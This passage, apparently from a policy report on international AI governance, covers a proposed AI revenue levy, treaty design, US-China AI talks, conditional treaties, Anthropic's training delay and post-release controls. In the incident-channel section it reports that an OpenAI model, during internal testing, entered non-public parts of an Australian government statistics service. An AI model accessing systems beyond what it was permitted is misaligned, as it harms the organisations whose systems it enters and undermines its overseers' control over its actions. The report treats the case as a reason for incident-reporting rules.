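|---|---|
| Base | A company's AI revenue is everything that it and firms under common control earn from customers in member states by selling general-purpose AI or products that depend on it. If the company sells AI in a package or gives it away with another product, it counts the price that an unrelated customer would pay for the AI alone. |
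| Trigger | A company owes the levy from the first year in which its AI revenue exceeds $1 billion. |
| Rate | All covered companies together owe 1% of their first $1 trillion of combined AI revenue, 3% of the next $4 trillion and 10% of anything above that. Each pays in proportion to its AI revenue. |
| Collector | Each member's tax authority collects the levy on sales in its territory and passes it to the fund within 30 days, without a new vote in parliament. |
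| Recipients | The fund divides the money among member states according to how many of their people live on less than $3 a day. It pays for networks, data and training until it receives $50 billion a year, and may then also pay cash. |
| Audit | The fund chooses and pays an auditor, who may inspect company accounts, records of use and the register of AI chips. Anyone who reports hidden revenue receives 10% of what the fund recovers. |
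| Penalty | A company that hides revenue pays double the missing levy. Each company deposits cash or shares worth two years' levy with a trustee, who draws on them if a payment is 90 days late. If the deposit runs out, all members suspend the company's right to sell AI. |

The companies would owe $2 billion on combined AI revenue of $200 billion, and $230 billion on combined revenue of $6 trillion. The total would be the same whether one company earned the revenue or 10 companies shared it, so competition would not shrink the fund the way it would under the Windfall Clause.

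The clause is meant to reproduce the conditions under which other benefit-sharing regimes produced payments. Companies need access to members' markets, the formula is set before the largest gains arrive, and tax authorities collect the money without a new appeal for funds. The formula uses revenue rather than profit because a company can reduce its reported profit by inflating its costs. The drawback is that companies pay even when they make a loss, and will probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

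If the levy is based on where customers live, a developer cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. But this design also lets other countries tax American companies, which the United States has resisted. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Members would need American consent, or enough combined market power to withstand such pressure.

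### Two ways to avoid paying

A company could hide AI revenue inside another product. It might include a powerful model in an office software subscription, raise the price by $20 a month and report that the AI was free. The auditor could check the reported revenue against the price of similar models that other companies sell separately, and against the computing that the company uses. Suppose the company reports $2 billion of AI revenue but runs a million chips to serve customers in member states. Renting those chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 billion. The gap would give the auditor a reason to investigate, though it would not prove evasion, because the company might be selling at a loss or leaving chips idle.

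The company could also route its sales through a country outside the agreement. It might sell access to a friendly reseller there for $100 million, and the reseller might charge European businesses $2 billion for it. Those businesses have a reason to report the full amount, because they deduct it from their taxable profits. Tax authorities could add up these deductions and compare the total with the sales the developer and reseller declared. Households do not claim such deductions, so members would need payment companies to report large foreign sellers of AI subscriptions. Since the reseller earns more than $1 billion from customers in member states, it would owe the levy itself and would lose its right to sell if it did not pay. Members would have to count resellers of the same model together, so that a developer could not split sales among several small ones to keep each below the threshold.

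The clause would cover cloud companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, but it would still not cover someone who downloads such a model and runs it on their own machines, because nobody sells that person anything.

States are harder to hold to the agreement than companies. To make such promises by the United States believable, *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests escrow, small reversible steps and penalties agreed in advance. It warns that these measures may stop working if AI makes one country so rich and secure that it could break its commitments with little harm to itself. Holding two years' levy in escrow would not restrain a government in that position. Other states would therefore have to obtain assets they control, such as data centers on their own territory, while the leading country still needs their cooperation.

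## Getting the United States, China and other states to join

A state joins a treaty only if it expects to be better off as a member. Strict rules require more of members, so fewer states tend to join. Negotiators therefore have to choose between a weak agreement with many members and a strong one with few.

### Why strict treaties stay small

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett studied this choice in environmental treaties. Because no world government can force states to join or stay, he reasons, a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

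Suppose 10 states could each release dangerous AI models. A state that adopts strict tests gives up 4 units of benefit, and each of the 10 states, including itself, gains 1.5 units from the added safety. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5 units, but if all 10 act, each has a net gain of 11.

| States in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
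| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | None left outside |

This treaty would have three members. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would give up and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. But a fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4.5 by staying out and only 2 by joining. The seven states outside the treaty are protected without contributing, and most of the possible gain is lost.

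In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett showed that states may do better with modest duties that every state accepts. If all 10 states made 40% of the effort, each would gain 4.4, compared with 0.5 for each member of the strict treaty.

That reasoning suits pollution better than AI. Making 40% of a pollution cut brings roughly 40% of the benefit, but a hacking test with a lax pass mark may stop nothing. The better choice therefore depends on the rule. Even modest incident warnings are useful, and they become more useful with more members. A limit on the largest training runs has to be strict, but it could begin with the United States and China, which have most of the computing power. Rules on open-weight release are the hardest case because they have to be strict and cover every country whose companies could publish a dangerous model.

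### Making the treaty wait for named states

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty binds nobody until certain states, or a certain number of states, have joined. If the treaty in the example required all 10 states, a state would get 11 by joining and 0, instead of 4.5, by refusing, because the treaty would not take effect without it.

The clause also removes the danger of signing first. In the earlier race model, a state that is careful while its rival cuts corners gets 0. With the clause, a state that signs first is not bound until its rival signs too, so until then it gets 1, the same as if it had not signed. But once both are bound, a state that would gain by cheating is still tempted to cheat, so the treaty also needs inspections and penalties.

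The threat to abandon the treaty also has to be believable. If nine states have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine would still get 9.5 each by going ahead. The tenth can predict that they will waive the clause and that it will get 13.5 without joining. The clause is most believable when it names states that the others would not go ahead without. For limits on frontier training, those states are the United States and China.

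If a treaty cannot take effect until a particular state ratifies it, that state can delay it for all the others. Industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change before it could take effect. The United States, with 36%, rejected it, which made Russia's ratification essential. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry to the WTO. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996, and 44 named states must ratify it before it takes effect. At the end of 2025, nine of them, including the United States and China, had not done so, so it was not in force.

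An AI treaty should therefore make its entry into force depend on ratification by a few named states or by states that together hold a set share of computing capacity. By the Paris Peace Forum's 2025 estimates, the United States and the EU could meet a threshold of 80% without China, while any threshold above 85% would require both the United States and China. The drafters would have to base the shares on capacity at a past date, as the Montreal Protocol did with 1986 consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals, so that states could not change the result by building data centers.

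American ratification is another obstacle, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. A president can make a political agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its chip controls. The talks made little progress. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce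 urgent AI risks*, say that this was not a formal agreement, because each side would have kept humans in control anyway. Official talks on AI risk then stopped for two years.

They resumed partly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and it gave access only to selected defenders. The program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. By then China was also taking extreme risks more seriously. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for such risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's.

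Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state groups and could begin within four to eight weeks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, about four months after the agreement, as part of a round of trade talks. Including AI in the trade talks gave it a place on a regular agenda, but also put it next to tariffs and chips, the subjects that had derailed the Geneva talks.

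Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the most concrete result so far, a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical and differ mainly in the forum's name. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a difference would matter more in a treaty, where a rule on "super intelligence" could be read as covering every chatbot or only systems that nobody has built.

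Before the next round of talks, due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump then told NBC that they favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the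 agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate talks on testing. The leaders' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### An incident channel without rules

The U.S. and Chinese governments are supposed to be able to warn each other quickly about serious incidents involving their models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by November 17 neither had explained which incidents count, who staffs the warning channel or what a government should do after an alert.

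A recent case shows why the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Suppose an American model did the same to a Chinese health ministry. If the channel covers only incidents that cause serious damage, the American government could stay silent, and China might discover the intrusion and take it for espionage. If the channel covers every intrusion by a model, companies would have to tell their own government about each one within hours, and American companies have no general duty to do so.

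Governments also need to know that somebody will answer when they call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel would depend less on political relations if governments staffed it at all hours with people who have permission to reply.

The hardest question is how governments should respond to an alert. A government that admits a model from one of its companies is attacking foreign banks would want help stopping it, but might face sanctions or retaliation instead. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two governments could agree that a prompt warning counts in the sender's favor, and that the receiver will ask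 for technical details before it retaliates.

Cold War experience suggests that these rules can come after the channel is set up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, but agreed only in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. Eight years would be far too long for AI because models change so quickly. The United States and China could move faster by adopting a short list of reportable incidents without a treaty and revising it at each round of the dialogue.

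### What each government wants

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Global rules | Opposes them as a threat to sovereignty and innovation | Supports them, with the UN at the center |
| Main interests | Keeping its lead; keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals | Development, wider access to AI and an equal say in the rules |
| Chips | Tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting | Wants the controls eased and is building its own chips |
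| Open-weight models | Encourages them | Relies on them to spread its technology |

Trump objects partly to letting an outside body decide, as his attack on a "globalist scheme" at the UN showed. In Shenzhen, he again opposed regulation that could hold AI back, while Xi called for keeping it under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent added that a technological lead is the best defense against Chinese models that attackers are already using. On this view, a common rule that slowed American companies would make the United States less safe. Trump's objection applies much less to exchanging test methods or warnings, because neither requires the United States to obey an outside body.

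China's foreign ministry wants "fair and reasonable" global governance and AI that benefits people widely, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) ("China's foreign ministry to maintain communication with the US through an AI dialogue"). This position fits China's leadership of the World AI Cooperation Organization and appeals to countries that feel excluded from Western bodies. China also risks little by taking it as long as American opposition prevents any strict rule. An offer of inspections that applied equally to China and the United States would be a better test of China's position.

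Chinese experts have set out conditions for cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges to be reciprocal, limited to high-risk subjects and open to developing countries. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone. She also does not want security to become an excuse for restricting open-source models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and favors narrow projects, such as joint exercises that simulate an AI incident.

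The two governments' interests overlap most on misuse by non-state groups, since criminals can turn either country's models against both. The most effective way to keep dangerous models from these groups is to restrict open-weight release, but neither government wants to do that. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. A rule that applied the same hacking test and pass mark to both countries' models would be harder to dismiss in this way, although it would still restrict China more often if more Chinese than American companies publish their best models.

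### Should the United States trade chips for safety?

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The deal would offer China something it plainly wanted in Geneva, and might secure commitments that China would not otherwise make, such as inspections of its data centers. But Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own. If that continues, the United States will have less to trade in a few years.

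Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all reject such a deal. One problem is that safety commitments are easier to reverse than chip sales. If the United States sold China the 32,000 chips in the earlier training example, China could drop its commitments the following year and keep the chips. Selling them in small batches, with an inspection before each, would limit the loss. Renting out computing power would limit it further, because the supplier can cut off access, but the chip rule that the United States announced on November 16 restricts such rentals.

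A deal could also teach China to treat safety as a favor to the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side shares its methods and adopts whatever it finds useful, regardless of what the other does. They would keep chip controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants to keep chip controls separate, but thinks the talks should eventually lead to limits on both countries' AI development.

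Whether the United States should offer China something in return for cooperation depends on what it is asking China to do. Some measures, such as testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, benefit a state even if others do not adopt them. Each country can take these without a deal, and the United States would be foolish to offer chips for them. But if a limit would leave a careful state behind a careless one, each government would want something in return for accepting it. An equal limit on the other side, with inspections, may be worth more to both than chips, and it does not strengthen a rival.

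### Coalitions that start without the two leaders

Other governments have not waited. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
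- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The duties to report incidents and admit independent experts could go into a deployment standard with little change, but researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that AI does what people want, so a standard could not include that guarantee. Britain has promised details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and is also opening its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. Burnham believes Britain can be an "honest broker" because of its ties to the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

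The G20 is a natural place to involve both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block or weaken a text. It would probably produce a broad agreement with few duties. Britain could use that agreement to endorse common tests, then invite a smaller group to adopt them as binding rules.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security took the opposite approach and started with willing signatories. The six countries that signed in November include France and Canada, and the 10 companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call covers two of the three leading American developers but not their government. A company can abandon its promises if a competitor that did not sign gains from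 its caution.

Coalitions like these can set an example, but they cannot limit frontier training by themselves, because all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 10% of AI computing capacity. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what a coalition can achieve without the major powers and how it can fail. More than 160 states joined without the United States, China or Russia, and the United States still used such mines very little in the following decades. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. Members of an AI coalition could likewise drop their limits if an outsider's AI began to threaten them.

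So far, the coalitions have mostly proceeded without the United States and China. They would have more influence over both countries if members made market access depend on a common test, since American and Chinese companies want foreign customers. A test already used in several large markets would also be ready for the two governments to adopt if an accident changed their minds.

### What each group could get for joining

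Benefits can persuade a state to join when it would otherwise stay out. In the example with 10 states, a fourth state loses 2.5 by joining the original three, but its caution is worth 1.5 to each of them, or 4.5 in all. The three can give it benefits worth slightly more than 2.5 and still gain overall.

However, each payer would then do better by leaving. It would get 4.5 outside the treaty, provided the other three carried on, compared with about 1.2 inside after paying its share. A participation clause can prevent this if it ends both the treaty and the payments whenever a founding member withdraws. Payments and the clause therefore work better together than either does alone.

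*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests four kinds of inducement the United States could offer: money and resources, access to frontier AI, help with national security, and a say when governments make important decisions. The table lists versions of these adapted to different groups of states, along with what China and other countries could offer in return.

| Group | What it could be asked to do | What it could be offered |
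|---|---|---|
| Poorer states | Adopt the common tests and refuse to host unapproved training | Money for networks and training, shared chips, and testers who work in local languages |
| Middle powers | Control key suppliers, open their data centers to inspectors and close their markets to untested models | Early access to defensive AI, a vote on the tests, and security guarantees |
| China | Accept inspections and limits on dangerous open-weight models | Equal limits on American companies, recognition of its tests, and a share in decisions |
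| United States | Accept inspections and limits on its own developers | The same from China, one certificate for many markets, and fewer attacks from abroad |

Poorer states are probably the easiest to bring in, because most have no frontier AI industry to restrain. But a benefit they would receive anyway gives them no reason to join. Aid for basic needs should not depend on AI policy, so the incentive has to be something extra, such as computing time on a shared pool of chips.

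Some middle powers have more to trade. The Netherlands has the machine maker ASML, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer such countries protection and money in return for securing the supply chain. Another possible benefit is access to a model that finds flaws in a country's banks and power grid, as in Anthropic's program for defenders. Such access is valuable, and the supplier can monitor and withdraw it. Governments could reward every country that adopted the common tests by opening such a program to it, which would cost little. The existing program excludes China, which shows how far the United States and China are from offering each other this benefit.

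Ordinary benefits may not be enough to persuade the leading AI states to join. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. If China gave up its most advanced AI projects for money, it would have to trust the United States to keep paying once the United States alone controlled the technology. China would probably want a share of that control, such as a vote on whether to train or release the next model.

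The same source also proposes using benefits to secure an American lead, which would give American developers time to test carefully. China would have good reason to see this as an attempt to make its rival's advantage permanent, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Equal limits would be easier for China to accept, but they would require the United States to give up part of its lead. American leaders are likely to consider that only if they come to fear losing control of the technology more than losing the race.

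## What to do when a treaty would come too late

In the middle case of the earlier worked example, many actors can obtain an ability about 20 months after governments propose a rule to cover it. A strict treaty would almost certainly take longer. Governments can still make some rules apply sooner, delay the spread of the ability, or prepare for attackers to have it.

### Applying a treaty before states ratify it

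States can agree to follow a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it, while their parliaments decide whether to ratify. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from January 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. Provisional application can also get inspectors into a country quickly. In September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, Syria offered to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and inspectors reached Damascus 17 days later. They went on to find gaps in what Syria had declared.

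Members of the trade agreement promised to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. A provisional AI treaty would probably have the same limit. An American president could control chip exports or share test results under existing law, but would probably need a new law from Congress to let foreign inspectors into private data centers.

Provisional application also saves only the time between signing and entry into force, and negotiation usually takes longer than that. For the Montreal Protocol, it would have saved 15 months. Even on the most generous count, states took 30 months to sign, and a rule that applied from the day of signing would still be 10 months late in the middle case.

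### Changing rules unless states object

A treaty on frontier models would need frequent revision, and shipping offers a way to revise a treaty without ratifying every change. The 1960 treaty on safety at sea required two-thirds of its members to accept each amendment. The amendments of 1966 to 1973 never took effect because too few governments got around to accepting them.

When states replaced the treaty on safety at sea in 1974, they reversed the default for technical amendments. An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments used this procedure for new security rules on ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and applied from July 2004. Nineteen months is quick for a treaty but slow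 for AI, so the period for objecting to a new hacking test might need to be about 60 days.

The drafters would also have to decide who can block a change. If they copied the tonnage rule, members with half of the world's AI computing capacity could block a change by objecting. By the Paris Peace Forum's estimates, the United States could then block any change alone and China could not block any, so China would be unlikely to sign. With a threshold of 10%, either country could block a change but the EU could not.

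National courts may also refuse to enforce amendments adopted by silence. In 2006, a US appeals court ruled that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members had made about a pesticide after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a law that requires a regulator to adopt each new pass mark, but legislators are more likely to accept such a procedure for pass marks than for entirely new duties.

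### Treaties with a trigger

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that brings a rule into effect when met. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still sign a treaty with a trigger, because a government that thinks the danger is remote does not expect to have to comply. They can also settle the details while no particular company stands to lose.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in 2025 with two conditions. If a training run exceeds a set amount of compute, the developer comes under strict oversight, with audits of its models, information security and management. If the international network of AI institutes that oversees the audits finds the risks unacceptable, it can pause development. Other proposals in their review add higher compute thresholds, above which only a joint international laboratory, or nobody, could train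 models.

An inspector can measure compute, but deciding what is "unacceptable" takes judgment, and the tests that inform it are immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher they cite, argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince skeptical policymakers, such as a randomized trial comparing what beginners can do with and without the model. Such a trial would be more convincing than a quiz, but it could take months, and the developer might release its next model in the meantime.

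The voting rule matters as much as the tests. Suppose five institutes examine a model. Each correctly identifies a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly judges a safe one to be dangerous 20% of the time. Their errors are independent.

| Votes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | More than 99% | 67% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
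| All five | 33% | Less than 0.1% |

Majority voting works well here, while requiring unanimity to delay a release would let through most of the dangerous models. But the institutes belong to governments, so three allied institutes could outvote the others for political reasons. The existing network would also need to include China and have the power to delay releases.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a way around vetoes. If a party complained that Iran was breaking the agreement, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. An AI treaty could let any two institutes start a pause that lasts 30 days unless a majority votes to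 end it.

### How triggers fail

A vague trigger makes it easy to delay. The head of the WHO can declare an international emergency when an "extraordinary event" threatens other countries. The WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August, after more than 900 people had died. A very exact trigger can fail too. From 2017, the World Bank sold bonds that would pay out if an epidemic met certain numerical conditions. One condition for Ebola was at least 20 deaths in a second country, so the bonds paid nothing for an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that killed more than 2,200 people.

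Developers can game a trigger that depends on one number. A company could stop a training run just below the compute threshold, or copy methods that let it reach the same ability with less compute. For instance, a threshold set between the compute used for Kimi K2.5 and for Grok 4 would have caught only one of them, though the two models are about equally capable. A government that feared a pause could also avoid running the test. The treaty could reduce both problems by using several conditions, any one of which would be enough to set off the trigger, and by treating a refusal to test as a failed test.

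A developer can also meet the condition in secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries. If a treaty had named a new break in widely used cryptography as a trigger, the condition could have been met months before other members knew. Members could require developers to report such results within days to institutes in several countries. But a government might order its companies not to comply so that it could use the weakness for spying.

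### Anthropic's six-week delay

Another response is to slow the technology down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

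The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that this delay adds a median of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because the delay affects one training run and not the research behind it. Anthropic's staff and models can keep looking for better methods in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can make up much of the lost time.

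Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait that long before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, to prevent AI from building its own successors without human guidance. Lifland's estimates suggest that waiting periods would achieve more than the delayed training run:

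| Waiting period before a new model may help improve the next ones | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model and slows the research itself. These figures are medians from wide ranges. They are based on the assumptions that developers keep to the shorter wait throughout the period of rapid automated progress, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

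The figure of two or three days covers only the effect on timing. If better security stops a rival from stealing the model, the six weeks could preserve months of lead. Lifland and colleagues praise the waiting period, but they also want a much longer pause, so they have some reason to emphasize how little a short one achieves.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but other companies and governments would want better evidence before slowing down themselves.

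### What a coordinated delay would need

If a leading company pauses alone, it can delay the frontier only until its nearest rival catches up. A company with a four-week lead that pauses for six weeks delays the frontier by four weeks at most, and then falls behind. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. So even if every American company paused together, they could delay the frontier by perhaps a year.

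Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about whether a year is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep American chip controls. Lifland thinks that learning to control superintelligent AI will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

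Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause first in the hope of a better agreement, at the risk of losing half or more of its lead if the talks failed after six months. A year of domestic caution would not be enough if safety research takes longer than Amodei expects.

A coordinated delay would need several things that do not yet exist:

- All developers close enough to overtake the others during the delay would have to take part.
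- The rules would have to limit research as well as the largest training runs.
- Inspectors would have to be able to detect a developer that kept going.
- Governments would have to authorize the delay, because competitors that agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law.
- The participants would have to agree what to do with the time and what would end the delay.

They would also have to choose what to limit. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. With this kind of trigger, developers and regulators would argue about whether each improvement was enough. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap requires less judgment about safety, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers in the same data center, which they cannot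 yet do reliably.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools. They want governments to have the option of a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

### Using a head start to repair cryptography

A lead is useful for safety only if somebody uses it to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI gave an unusually clear example after they found cryptographic weaknesses. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the details and withheld their methods. They also moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They say the newer American standards do not share the weaknesses.

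The US government then warned everyone else in general terms. On December 2, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA the same day urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) lists eight companies that backed a faster transition, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Their support matters beyond the United States because they can upgrade customers in many countries through ordinary software updates.

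The defenders were lucky to have a replacement ready. The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for new methods in 2016 because of the danger from future quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. If that work had started only when the AI models found the weaknesses, a head start of a few months would have been far too short.

It may still be too short for many organizations. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its end-of-2030 deadline for upgrading the highest-priority systems. If another developer found the same weaknesses in seven months, roughly the upper end of the measured lag in hacking ability, those systems could remain exposed for three and a half years. Nobody knows whether that lag applies to unreleased models doing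 advanced mathematics. The NCSC expects criminals to be unable to exploit the discovery, and says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. But a government could record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns to break the older methods, and later upgrades would not protect those recordings.

Some countries had more warning than others. The NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels from its American partner, while governments without such ties may have learned of it from the press. The NSA also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so other governments may wonder how long it knew before it warned anyone. An international standard could set a maximum delay between such a discovery and a confidential warning to other governments. But the more governments receive technical details, the more likely one of them is to use the weakness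 instead of repairing it.

### What governments can still control after release

A model's weights are hard to take back once they leak. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta requested their removal but could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Such a copy can run on a computer with no internet connection, so a law against possessing the model might deter companies and universities but would have little effect on criminals.

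Governments can still make harmful use harder by controlling other things that an attacker needs:

| What governments can control | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale computing | Cloud companies can identify large customers and cut off those running attacks | A small attack needs little computing, and attackers can use stolen accounts |
| Hosting services | Websites can stop distributing a model, and companies that run it for customers can filter requests | Private copies and hosts in countries with lax rules |
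| Physical materials | Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer | A buyer can look for a company that does not check |
| Vulnerable systems | Repairs stop an attack whichever model the attacker uses | Owners may not know about a flaw or may not install the repair |

Controls on computing do more to limit how many attacks someone can run than to prevent them from attacking at all. AISI measured a cost of $0.28 per hacking task for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would cost $280, which hardly any cloud company would notice. A million would cost $280,000 and be harder to hide.

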